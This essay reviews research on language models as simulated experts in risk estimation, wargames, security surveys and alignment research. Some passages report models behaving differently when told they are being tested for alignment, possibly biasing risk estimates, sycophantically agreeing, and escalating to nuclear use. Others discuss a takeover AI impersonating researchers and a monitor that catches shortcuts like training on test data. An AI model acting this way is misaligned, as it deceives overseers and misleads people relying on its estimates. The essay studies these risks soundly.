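Simulated experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security specialists with different backgrounds, and for each estimate it went through these steps:

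1. Work out what skills the benchmark task requires, and how an AI with those skills would help an attacker.
2. Set a range of plausible values.
3. Check the range for over- or underconfidence and consider what it would imply in practice.
4. Give a final estimate with reasons.

The researchers left out the second round because it hadn't significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. One human expert then reviewed the results for implausible values.

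Murray and colleagues compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed those of the human experts, but their estimates of the other three factors were often significantly lower. They also estimated a lower total risk, by a margin that grew with the AI's assumed ability, and expressed less uncertainty.

Because the factors are multiplied, moderate errors in the same direction produce a large error in the total. If simulated experts estimate the probability correctly but underestimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by a third each, their estimate of the total will be (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the correct figure.

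### What a high correlation leaves untested

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on a task with known answers. A simulated panel saw how often various AI agents succeeded on a hacking benchmark and predicted a missing success rate. The simulated experts' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

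Most of the improvement came from telling the panel the agents' names. Without names or descriptions, the correlation within each type of task was 0.30 on one benchmark and negative on the other two. So the test mainly shows that language models know which AI agents are good at hacking. That knowledge is relevant, but estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware requires much more.

A high correlation between simulated and human experts can also hide large differences in the size of their estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two human panels how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with AI systems of five levels of ability. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with simulated panels. The human and simulated panels' estimates all rose with the AI's ability,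 and any two panels whose estimates do this will correlate strongly. Yet the two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points, and no one knows which was right. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel and so was at least 11.6 points away from the other. Opus 4.1 differed from the closer panel by 12.8 points.

The direction of the error also depends on the model. On the ransomware scenario, Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers and attempts than the human experts did, whereas Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower estimates in the original study. The prompts also differed, but a user can't correct simulated estimates by always raising them. On sea level rise, both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave lower estimates than the experts. They predicted that under strong warming, melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by about 65 millimeters by 2050, while a human panel had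 predicted 120. The panel's study was old enough to be in the models' training data, so possible exposure to the experts' estimates doesn't guarantee that a model will match them.

The spread of a simulated panel is an even poorer guide. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz measured how far apart the estimates were before and after the simulated experts read a summary of each other's views:

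| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Discussion nearly eliminated the disagreement between personas, but there is no reason to think it made the answer five times as certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the disagreement before discussion and by the differences between models. When they replaced the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates in the malware study changed by only 2 to 3 points.

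Personas on the same model can also make the same mistake. The briefing for the ransomware study gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000). When the researchers asked about the amount paid, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who don't pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the experts' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

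Averaging more personas does little about such errors. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of k experts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging five experts' forecasts reduces the variance to 36% of a single expert's if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only to 84% if the correlation is 0.8. At 0.8, even a thousand experts would leave it at about 80%. These correlations are invented, but the small differences between personas suggest that simulated panels are closer to the second case. Comparing a simulated panel with human experts will reveal some of its shared errors, but not those the humans also make, perhaps because they rely on the same reports.

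### Advice from specialists in AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) summarizes a workshop of 22 specialists and related research. Some participants were wary of simulated experts because little evidence supports them. Many still wanted to find out whether simulated experts work, since few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give useful estimates.

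The cited research is promising but limited. Quarks and colleagues showed that simulated estimates of cyber risk were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but did not show that they were accurate in absolute terms. Selby and colleagues found that expert personas helped when models supplied starting probabilities for statistical analyses, but that the models were biased toward well-documented subjects and inconsistent with one another. Capstick and colleagues used models to turn experts' plain-language knowledge into such probabilities, but tested this on tasks like clinical classification, which are much better defined than most AI risks.

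Jackson and colleagues advise putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human experts, and using their estimates alongside human oversight and other methods. They also call for tests in each area of risk, and prioritize comparing models over comparing prompts in those tests. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the choice of model matters more than the persona.

They also worry about circularity, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A sufficiently capable model might recognize what an estimate is for and bias its answer. Using several models would help only if they didn't all do this.

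The estimates need to be more accurate for some uses than for others. Two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank defenses in the same order, which Jackson and colleagues regard as useful agreement. Simulated experts may already be good enough to help rank defenses. They are much less suitable for a rule that stops a company from releasing an AI system once the expected damage passes a fixed amount, because an estimate that is 70% too low could place a dangerous system under the limit.

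## Simulated security professionals in a wargame and in surveys

Besides estimating risks, simulated security experts could stand in for officials in wargames, exercises in which people take roles in an invented crisis and decide what to do. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, describes the results of wargames as human data, because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers and culture. Simulated players would have to reproduce some of those beliefs and attitudes to be good substitutes.

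### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most detailed comparison with real experts is by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, who played in 48 teams. (The abstract of the conference version of *Human vs. Machine* gives 107 experts.) The players acted as deputies to US cabinet members, and the game had two moves:

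1. Chinese militia boats harass a US carrier group near Taiwan. The team recommends when the ships may fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled defense system. The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy and the crew's training.
2. Whatever the team recommended, the system fires on the boats and kills Chinese fishermen. The team chooses a response. In some games China seeks more control over Taiwan, and in others it wants to keep the status quo.

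A team could choose any combination of 21 actions across the two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and descriptions of six players based on the real participants. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then its decisions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each version of the setup.

| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the experts' frequency, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
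| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

A "match" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. If the experts chose an action in half of their 48 games, a model could choose it almost 18 percentage points more or less often and still count as a match. Some of GPT-3.5's 16 matches may therefore be real differences that the experiment was too small to detect.

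Lamparth and colleagues also plotted each game's choices as a point on a two-dimensional map. The experts' and models' points overlapped considerably, while random choices landed elsewhere. But resembling experts more than random choices do is a weak test, and the map treats all actions as equally important. A model could match the experts on 20 of the 21 actions (95%) and still start six times as many gunfights, by firing first in 30% of games rather than 5%.

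The real differences were less dramatic, but some concerned the use of force. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI system pick targets while a human decided when to fire. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was 23 percentage points more likely than either newer model to fire on the Chinese vessels.

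The models also reacted to instructions in unexpected ways. The briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including this list made GPT-3.5 about 17 points more likely to fire on the vessels.

The simulations were better at reproducing which factors changed the experts' decisions. China's posture affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's choices were also affected by the crew's training. This resembles the results for survey experiments, where models predict effects better than opinions, although three comparisons are very little evidence.

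### Meetings without disagreement

In the simulated meetings, nearly every official spoke once, named a preferred option and agreed with the others, and the chair then announced a consensus. In one GPT-4 discussion, the Deputy Secretary of State preferred to hold fire in all circumstances, but immediately conceded that this might not be practical and sided with the majority, although nobody had argued against holding fire. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the models that the players had to discuss the options to reach agreement. The main exception was the AI weapon, whose accuracy the officials briefly considered. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

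The discussions were poor, but they changed the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues compared games in which the model stated the team's decision directly with games in which it first wrote a discussion of varying length. The teams chose more aggressive actions after a discussion, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions in total after a discussion, which took them further from the experts.

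The lists may be longer because, in the transcripts, several officials each propose something different and the chair recommends a combination of their proposals. In a real meeting, somebody would probably argue that one of the proposals was a bad idea.

Longer lists may also explain part of the increase in aggressiveness. The researchers scored aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. For the second move, they classed everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, so a team that selects more options will tend to look more aggressive. The longer lists probably don't explain the whole effect, because the discussions also made passive choices, such as holding fire at all costs, less common in the first move.

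### Pacifists and sociopaths

Changing the simulated players' backgrounds, such as age, gender and profession, made no significant difference to any action. Lamparth and colleagues then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. This also made no significant difference in either move, for any model. With 80 games per version, the test could have missed differences of up to about 16 points, but teams of pacifists and sociopaths should differ by much more than that when deciding whether to open fire.

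The descriptions had too little effect, which is the opposite of caricature. This is possibly because every player also had an official role, such as Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the model may have written what is typical of someone in that office. If so, the same descriptions might have mattered more in a game without official roles.

Another experiment suggests that a model may need help turning a character into decisions. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, gave four models 50 varied personas for a map-conquest game similar to Risk. When the models read a persona and directly set priorities for play, such as how much to favor attacking the strongest opponent, the priorities differed little between personas. In another version, the models first answered a questionnaire in character, with items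 such as "I deserve special treatment", and a fixed formula converted the answers into priorities. These priorities fit the personas much better, and personas described as strategic thinkers played better.

Part of this improvement comes from the researchers' decisions about how each answer would affect play. Users could still try something similar with a simulated expert by first asking how the expert weighs particular risks and drawbacks, then asking for a decision that follows from those answers.

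### Newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repeat with 2026 models, but it used students instead of experts. The students took part in four training exercises from US universities, on topics such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Each group played one country or organization and chose economic, security and political actions from short menus. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same materials and an expert label, "experienced geopolitical intelligence analyst".

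In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%. That is hardly better than choosing at random, which would match about 17% to 33% of the time because each menu had three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing complexity of the scenarios. A simpler explanation is that the students discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices, while the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in one reply. The models apparently had to respond to events they hadn't seen. The first round is the fairer test, but each role had only one group of students, so there is no way of knowing how often two groups would have agreed.

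The models' explanations mostly emphasized stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Experts on Russia noticed something similar in a game where 15 NATO defense attachés and senior officers played against a simulated Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model, an off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0", combined legal claims, energy cuts and deniable operations in ways that the officers and outside experts recognized as Russian. But the experts found it too rational. It made no nuclear threats or disproportionate moves, and the simulated agencies worked together without the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper the real ones.

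Some of that restraint came from the prompt, which penalized escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than its leader. The game was also played only once, with an old model. Still, the game shows why a convincing opponent may not be a faithful one. Worman and Rooney (2025), who study wargames at the research organization RAND, warn that using AI to impersonate an adversary's decision-makers risks creating "a dangerous mirage of knowledge".

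Other recent studies found that models escalated far more readily. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in nuclear crises, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games. In League and Dawson's own small trials, the simulated countries avoided war until the researchers told one of them to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

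The design of the game seems to explain much of the difference:

- **Deadlines:** King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes GPT-5.2 as relatively restrained in Payne's open-ended games, but willing to escalate to the highest nuclear levels when it faced a deadline.
- **Known endings and talks:** In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of ordinary games ended in war. This rose to 100% when the players knew which period would be the last, and fell to 42.5% when rivals could communicate.
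- **A hint of being tested:** Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100.
- **The country:** Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put different countries into the same scenarios. Seven of eight models threatened or used nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea.

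None of these four results includes a comparison with human players. Real leaders might also escalate under a deadline, and North Korea might really be more willing to make nuclear threats, so the models' behavior could be faithful or a caricature. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only when researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single run of such a simulation may give an unrepresentative answer. None of these newer studies repeated the test with people described as pacifists and sociopaths, so it remains unclear whether current models would still ignore such descriptions when simulating a whole team.

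### Staff in security operations centers

Security operations centers are the teams that watch an organization's computer networks for attacks. Their staff are busy and often bound by confidentiality, so researchers struggle to survey them. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested whether models could answer instead, using three sets of human answers:

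- six professionals from different sectors, whom they surveyed about the use of AI at work;
- a published survey of 20 practitioners about security alarms;
- yearly industry surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, from 2017 to 2025, except 2020.

The researchers ran GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, ten times each. In the first test, they gave the models descriptions matching the six professionals. The models' answers resembled the professionals' very little, and answers for the same persona overlapped only partly between runs.

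Six people are too few to show how well models simulate the profession, and the six disagreed considerably with each other. Many questions were also about the respondent's own workplace, such as how much of its work it had automated. Knowing that someone is a hospital analyst doesn't reveal this, and another hospital analyst couldn't have answered for them either. Simulated finance chiefs had the same problem with their companies' expected revenue.

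The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Random answers to the single-choice questions scored zero, although random answers to a five-option question should match about a fifth of the time. So a score of zero may not mean that no answers matched.

### Consistent and wrong

In the other two tests, each model's answers for the whole group were nearly identical from run to run but differed from the human answers. Repeating a run, like adding personas to a simulated panel of forecasters, doesn't remove a shared error. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

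Group totals can also be stable when the simulated individuals are not. If one simulated analyst answers "yes" and another "no", and they swap answers in the next run, the total stays the same, so a researcher who checked only the totals would miss that both analysts were inconsistent.

How far the models were from the 20 practitioners depends heavily on the measure. Giarimpampa and colleagues used one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shapes of two distributions, and another based on

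χ² = Σ (model's share − human share)² / human share

Dividing by the human share gives much more weight to errors on rare answers. Suppose the practitioners split 60%, 35% and 5% among three options, and a model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the first measure gives about 0.96 and the second 0.68. In the real results, too, most models looked close to the practitioners on the first measure and far from them on the second.

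With 20 respondents, however, 5% is a single person. If two of the 12 people who chose the first option in this example had chosen the third, the same prediction would have scored 0.98 instead of 0.68 on the second measure. Another group of 20 real practitioners might also have scored badly, so the survey is too small to show how much of the mismatch comes from the models. The SANS surveys are better evidence, because the models didn't come close in any year, even on the more lenient measure.

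Giarimpampa and colleagues also observed that the professionals gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers, while the models tended to give moderate ones that resembled general best practice. Bang and colleagues likewise found that simulated publics varied less within each party than real ones.

### Answers that don't follow the years

The models' match with the SANS surveys was about equally poor from 2017 to 2025 and no better for years covered by their training data, so the models were probably not recalling the published results. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce fixed general knowledge and don't follow changes in the profession.

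That is plausible, because much of what a model learns about security work has no clear date. The Dennett replica similarly mixed up different periods of his career. The prompt may also have contributed. The researchers say they asked for answers reflecting each year, but their published template doesn't mention the year, so the year may not have been prominent in the prompt.

Simulated answers can change over time even if their mismatch with human answers stays constant. If real use of automation rose from 30% to 50% and a model's estimate rose from 50% to 70%, the model would be 20 points too high both times but would have followed the change exactly. The researchers did report that the simulated answers stayed largely the same across years. A more direct test would compare the change in each simulated answer with the change in the corresponding human one.

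### One model playing the whole panel

The prompt for the first two tests told the model to "imagine you are a population" of experts and to number each expert's answers, so when the model wrote the fourth expert's answers, the first three experts' answers were already in its context. It could repeat them or vary them to make the panel look diverse, and neither would reflect what the fourth expert thinks. Lamparth and colleagues also used one model to simulate their officials together in a single text.

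Simulating each expert in a separate conversation would prevent one from copying another, but Giarimpampa and colleagues did not test whether this would improve the match. The SANS prompt asked directly for percentages. In surveys of the public, that works better than simulating individuals, but the SANS results were still poor. The models were old and small, so it's hard to know how much of the failure would recur with current ones.

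Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend testing a questionnaire on simulated staff before sending it to real staff. This can reveal, for example, that a question about "automation" doesn't distinguish fixed rules from AI, which the researcher can check by rereading the question.

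## Simulated alignment researchers as a source of ideas

Alignment researchers work on problems such as how to train a model not to deceive people and how to find hidden goals in its internal activity. Few people do this work, and some of them expect dangerous AI within years, so they have often discussed having language models write what alignment researchers would write, but much faster.

### The argument about imitation

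The alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth examined this idea at a time when 2025 was still in the future. He began with the case in favor. Simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and they could work faster. An imitation is also about as trustworthy as the people it imitates, provided that training really produces an imitation and not a system with goals of its own. He assumed this for the sake of argument. His case against relying on imitation goes roughly as follows:

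1. A true simulation would copy a researcher's mind and let it work for decades somewhere safe. What people usually propose is text prediction, where a model writes what would probably appear under a heading such as "a post by this researcher from 2050".
2. The predicted post is useful only if it contains ideas that nobody has written down yet, so the model must go well beyond its training data.
3. A model that can do this may also predict what 2050 will be like. If it expects an AI to have taken over by then, the likeliest author of the post is that AI, posing as the researcher and trying to influence the reader.
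4. A prompt can't fix this by describing a safer world. It only selects among texts that could appear in our world, and an AI that had taken over could write the description too.
5. Imitation therefore helps most when humanity is already likely to succeed.

He measured the shortfall in bits. If the chance of success on the current path is p, humanity needs −log₂(p) bits of improvement, which is 5 bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about 20 bits for 1 in a million. Researchers might be able to edit a model's internals so that its predictions assume there will be no takeover. But if the model gives a safe future a one-in-a-million chance, most of the futures without a takeover will be bizarre ones in which nobody is doing alignment research, such as those where an asteroid has killed everyone.

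Staying too close to existing writing seems to be a bigger problem for current models than going too far beyond it. When GPT-5.1 imitated researchers working on a new topic, it often reused their earlier research, and the Dennett replica mixed up decades of Dennett's career. A model asked for a post from 2050 would probably write a 2026 post and change the date. The argument also fits base models best, because a post-trained assistant playing a role isn't predicting which text would appear online. The warning about an impostor AI would matter much more for a far stronger predictor.

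johnswentworth did not reject imitation outright. He called it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If models reached human level next month and nobody could delay their release, he would ask them for future alignment research, starting with dates in the near future and reading the results before going further.

### Replies

One commenter suggested simulating the same short work period repeatedly. Each time, the simulated researcher starts at the same date, with no memory of earlier rounds but with written notes from all of them. The model never has to predict a distant year, so a future AI is much less likely to figure in its predictions, though an AI takeover within the short period would still be a problem. The model can also occasionally query the real researcher about what they would do next, to check that its predictions are still accurate.

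This seems the best reply, because it addresses both the impostor and the difficulty of extrapolating. AI agents now handle long tasks in a similar way, using fresh sessions and a file of notes. But the checks only work if the real researcher can tell whether they would have taken a given step, and this gets harder as the notes fill with work they have never seen.

Another commenter objected that asking a model to imagine an unlikely world is different from asking it to do a lot of optimization. For example, a prompt could describe an ordinary-looking sequence of rainy and sunny days that happened to change the turnout in a few elections and put politicians who favor strict AI rules into office. Each day's weather is plausible, and the resulting world is safer. The commenter admitted that a clever model might suspect the weather had been chosen deliberately.

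Others pointed out that models learn from fiction and from mistaken or outdated texts, none of which describe the world as it is. johnswentworth answered that people in our world wrote all of those texts. A story about a safe 2050 contains what a present-day author imagines, but the exercise is meant to produce ideas that no present-day author has.

Critics have also questioned the claim that an imitation is as trustworthy as the original. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, which discusses the same proposal, worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances and that imitations would inherit this problem. Running thousands of copies of one researcher at high speed would put the imitations in unusual circumstances.

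The most modest suggestion was to have a model quickly produce many ideas in the role of current researchers, criticize them and pass the promising ones to people. This only requires that some of the ideas are good and that people recognize them, so it can work without a faithful simulation or a view of the future.

### Replicas of alignment researchers

Some supporters want replicas of particular people, which they see as a crude substitute for uploading their minds. One proposal was to take researchers such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organizations, and fine-tune the best available model on everything each has written, repeating this whenever a better model comes out. Users could ask a replica to find ways around a safety measure or explain how a seemingly simple solution might fail.

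The prototype was only a long prompt that told ChatGPT it was the world's top alignment expert and listed its beliefs. A reader suggested a good test, in which the replica and the researcher answer the same questions and the researcher rates the replica as a substitute. The proposal itself included no such results.

In 2025, supporters discussed a replica of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's cofounder. The main evidence was one participant's own account of building a replica of themselves by having Gemini 2.5 search about eight megabytes of their writing. The participant found its answers surprisingly good at times, and said it had criticized ideas and helped design the software it ran on. They expected no brilliant insights from a Yudkowsky replica that year, but thought it could take over routine work such as evaluating models.

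These are one enthusiast's impressions, and without a baseline, Gemini might have been just as helpful with the software if it hadn't read any of the person's writing. A skeptic in the same discussion expected a replica to keep the usual weaknesses of language models, such as making things up, getting distracted and failing to learn from experience. Evidence from other researchers' papers partly supports the skeptic, since a researcher's earlier papers did almost nothing to bring a model's reasoning on a new topic closer to the researcher's.

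Plain models had disappointed some alignment researchers too. *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), written by a researcher who works on mathematical and philosophical questions, reported that models were useful for programming but produced "garbage" on technical safety work. They agreed enthusiastically with whatever the researcher said and summarized it back. Claude also tended to offer Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever problem came up. The models were mostly older than Claude 3, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The bias toward a familiar method is still worth checking for, because a simulated critic of Anthropic's approach might recommend that same approach.

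As a remedy, the author proposed closer collaboration, in which engineers build tools for researchers who have their own ideas and can correct the model in detail. Unlike with a replica or an autonomous researcher, the person still chooses the direction.

### Novel on paper

Brainstorming is easier to test than imitation because an idea can be useful even if no real researcher would have had it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts'.

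In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

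Expert reviewers overrated the model's ideas until somebody had tried them, so a high novelty rating for an untested idea is weak evidence that the idea will work. The result comes from an older model and a small sample of 43 projects, but the same problem probably affects alignment proposals, many of which nobody ever implements.

Scoring ideas one at a time also hides how similar they are. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and simulated ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

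| Type of idea | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Connects separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Connects separate lines of work, machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Uses a method that mainly combines existing ones | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The human papers were more likely than the models' ideas to replace one faulty component or separate two things that earlier work had confused. In a closer look at two models, "replace" was the main action in 9% of human ideas and under 1% of the models' ideas, while "integrate" was the main action in 2% of human ideas and 34% of the models' ideas.

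Part of this gap may come from the task. A model that is given a handful of papers and asked to find gaps across them will think of connecting them, while the human authors may have started from a failed experiment and found most of those papers later. The prompt also described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas". When the researchers removed that phrase, the share of connecting ideas fell from 50% to 45% for one model and rose from 52% to 55% for another, so the phrase wasn't the main cause.

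Extended reasoning didn't help. It raised the share of connecting ideas in the two models tested, in one case from 50% to 71%. Replacing the abstracts with the models' own summaries of the full papers also raised the share. An alignment researcher who wants something other than "combine interpretability with debate" should probably ask for a specific kind of idea, such as an assumption to drop or a measurement that nobody has made.

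### How alike the ideas are

Asking several different models might produce more variety. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* with 12 models from four developers. Each model read about 100 papers in materials science and biology and proposed ten new hypotheses for extending each paper.

| | Materials science | Biology |
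|---|---|---|
| Similarity between ideas from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between ideas from different developers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The number of distinct ideas is a statistical estimate that would be 1 for ten identical ideas and 10 for ten unrelated ones. Using ten models added only about 0.5 distinct ideas in biology and 0.7 in materials science. But every hypothesis had to extend the same paper, which guarantees some similarity. The experiment didn't include human scientists, and ten people reading the same paper might also have produced far fewer than ten distinct ideas.

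Studies that include people suggest that models are more alike than people are, at least on tasks other than research. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that different models' answers to creative prompts resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for shared model families and differences in format. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that better prompting can make individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas still cluster around digital technology.

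Pooling did better in a study of product ideas for college students. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) mixed ideas from four developers' models and got a diversity score of 0.763, close to the human score of 0.773. But the best model in the mix scored 0.756 by itself and the worst scored 0.682, so the main benefit of pooling was that the user didn't need to find out which model's ideas were the most varied.

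### Whether personas widen the range

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) make the clearest comparison with plain resampling. They ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions in each condition, with ten fitness product ideas per session, and gave 99 people the same task. They sorted each idea by its area of fitness, the need it served and the form of the product, then counted the different combinations.

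| Source of the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| No persona | 89 |
| A different fitness entrepreneur in each session | 164 |
| A different ordinary person in each session | 208 |
| 99 people | 208 |

Varied personas therefore more than doubled the range that resampling gave. Personas of ordinary people, drawn at random from a large collection, worked better than those of real entrepreneurs, even though the entrepreneurs knew far more about fitness. One of the ordinary people was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model represents famous people in one industry similarly because the same texts mention them. If so, a panel of ten well-known alignment researchers might produce a narrower range of ideas than ten people with unrelated jobs.

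Ordinary people had a smaller advantage with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Without personas, this model's sessions began even more alike than GPT-4o's, so varying the starting point may matter more with newer models.

Within a session, a model playing an ordinary persona kept returning to that persona's concerns and explored new categories more slowly than it did without a persona. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then develop them. Using this procedure with ordinary personas, the model produced 240 combinations in 83 sessions, compared with 196 from 83 people. The procedure didn't help people.

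The count measures how varied the ideas are, not how good they are. A retired politician persona may produce a good idea for a fitness product but a useless one for detecting deception in a neural network. For alignment, personas with relevant but different training, such as an auditor or an evolutionary biologist, seem a sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested this.

There is less evidence on expert personas. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed business ideas that another team had generated with GPT-4. Across four comparisons, an expert persona changed the average similarity between ideas by −0.017 to +0.022, far less than the gap between GPT-4 and people. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four, the opposite of Deng and colleagues' result, and it isn't clear why. In a later test with GPT-4o, however, Terwiesch and colleagues found that varied personas increased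 diversity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also supports using varied personas, for story plots.

Professional labels can at least change what a model recommends. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna play 1,000 scientists from four groups and choose among unanswered questions about immune cells. The groups chose differently, and the molecular geneticists' choices differed most from those of the senior immunologists. But the paper compared only simulated groups, so real geneticists may not share those priorities. The model may have matched "geneticist" with questions that mention genes, much as GPT-5.1 assigned the "biological" view of personal identity to philosophers of biology.

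Some simpler methods widen the range without any persona:

- **Different reading lists.** *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) examined 45,000 machine learning ideas from ten models. Ideas based on the same set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any papers. With different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing them raised the overall diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. This advantage has shrunk in newer models.
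- **Asking for something different.** Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, told models to make each response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. Diversity rose in all three models they tested, automatic quality scores rose too, and the cost was only about 10% more text.
- **Planning the directions first.** Ibrahim and colleagues also had a model list five broad directions, then generated an equal number of ideas in each. Combining this with the previous instruction gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost.

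The tasks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were writing stories and slogans and finding unusual uses for objects, so the last two methods may work less well for research. They are still worth trying before building a panel of simulated researchers. The reading lists are especially attractive for alignment work because a set of papers gives the model more content to build on than a name, which mostly gives it a style.

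### Researchers without a persona

In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took a different approach in work for an Anthropic research program. Their agents don't imitate any particular researcher, and they test their own ideas. Each project concerned one of ten failures, such as deception, power seeking, or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in a small open model:

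1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and write a short paper on it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

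The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

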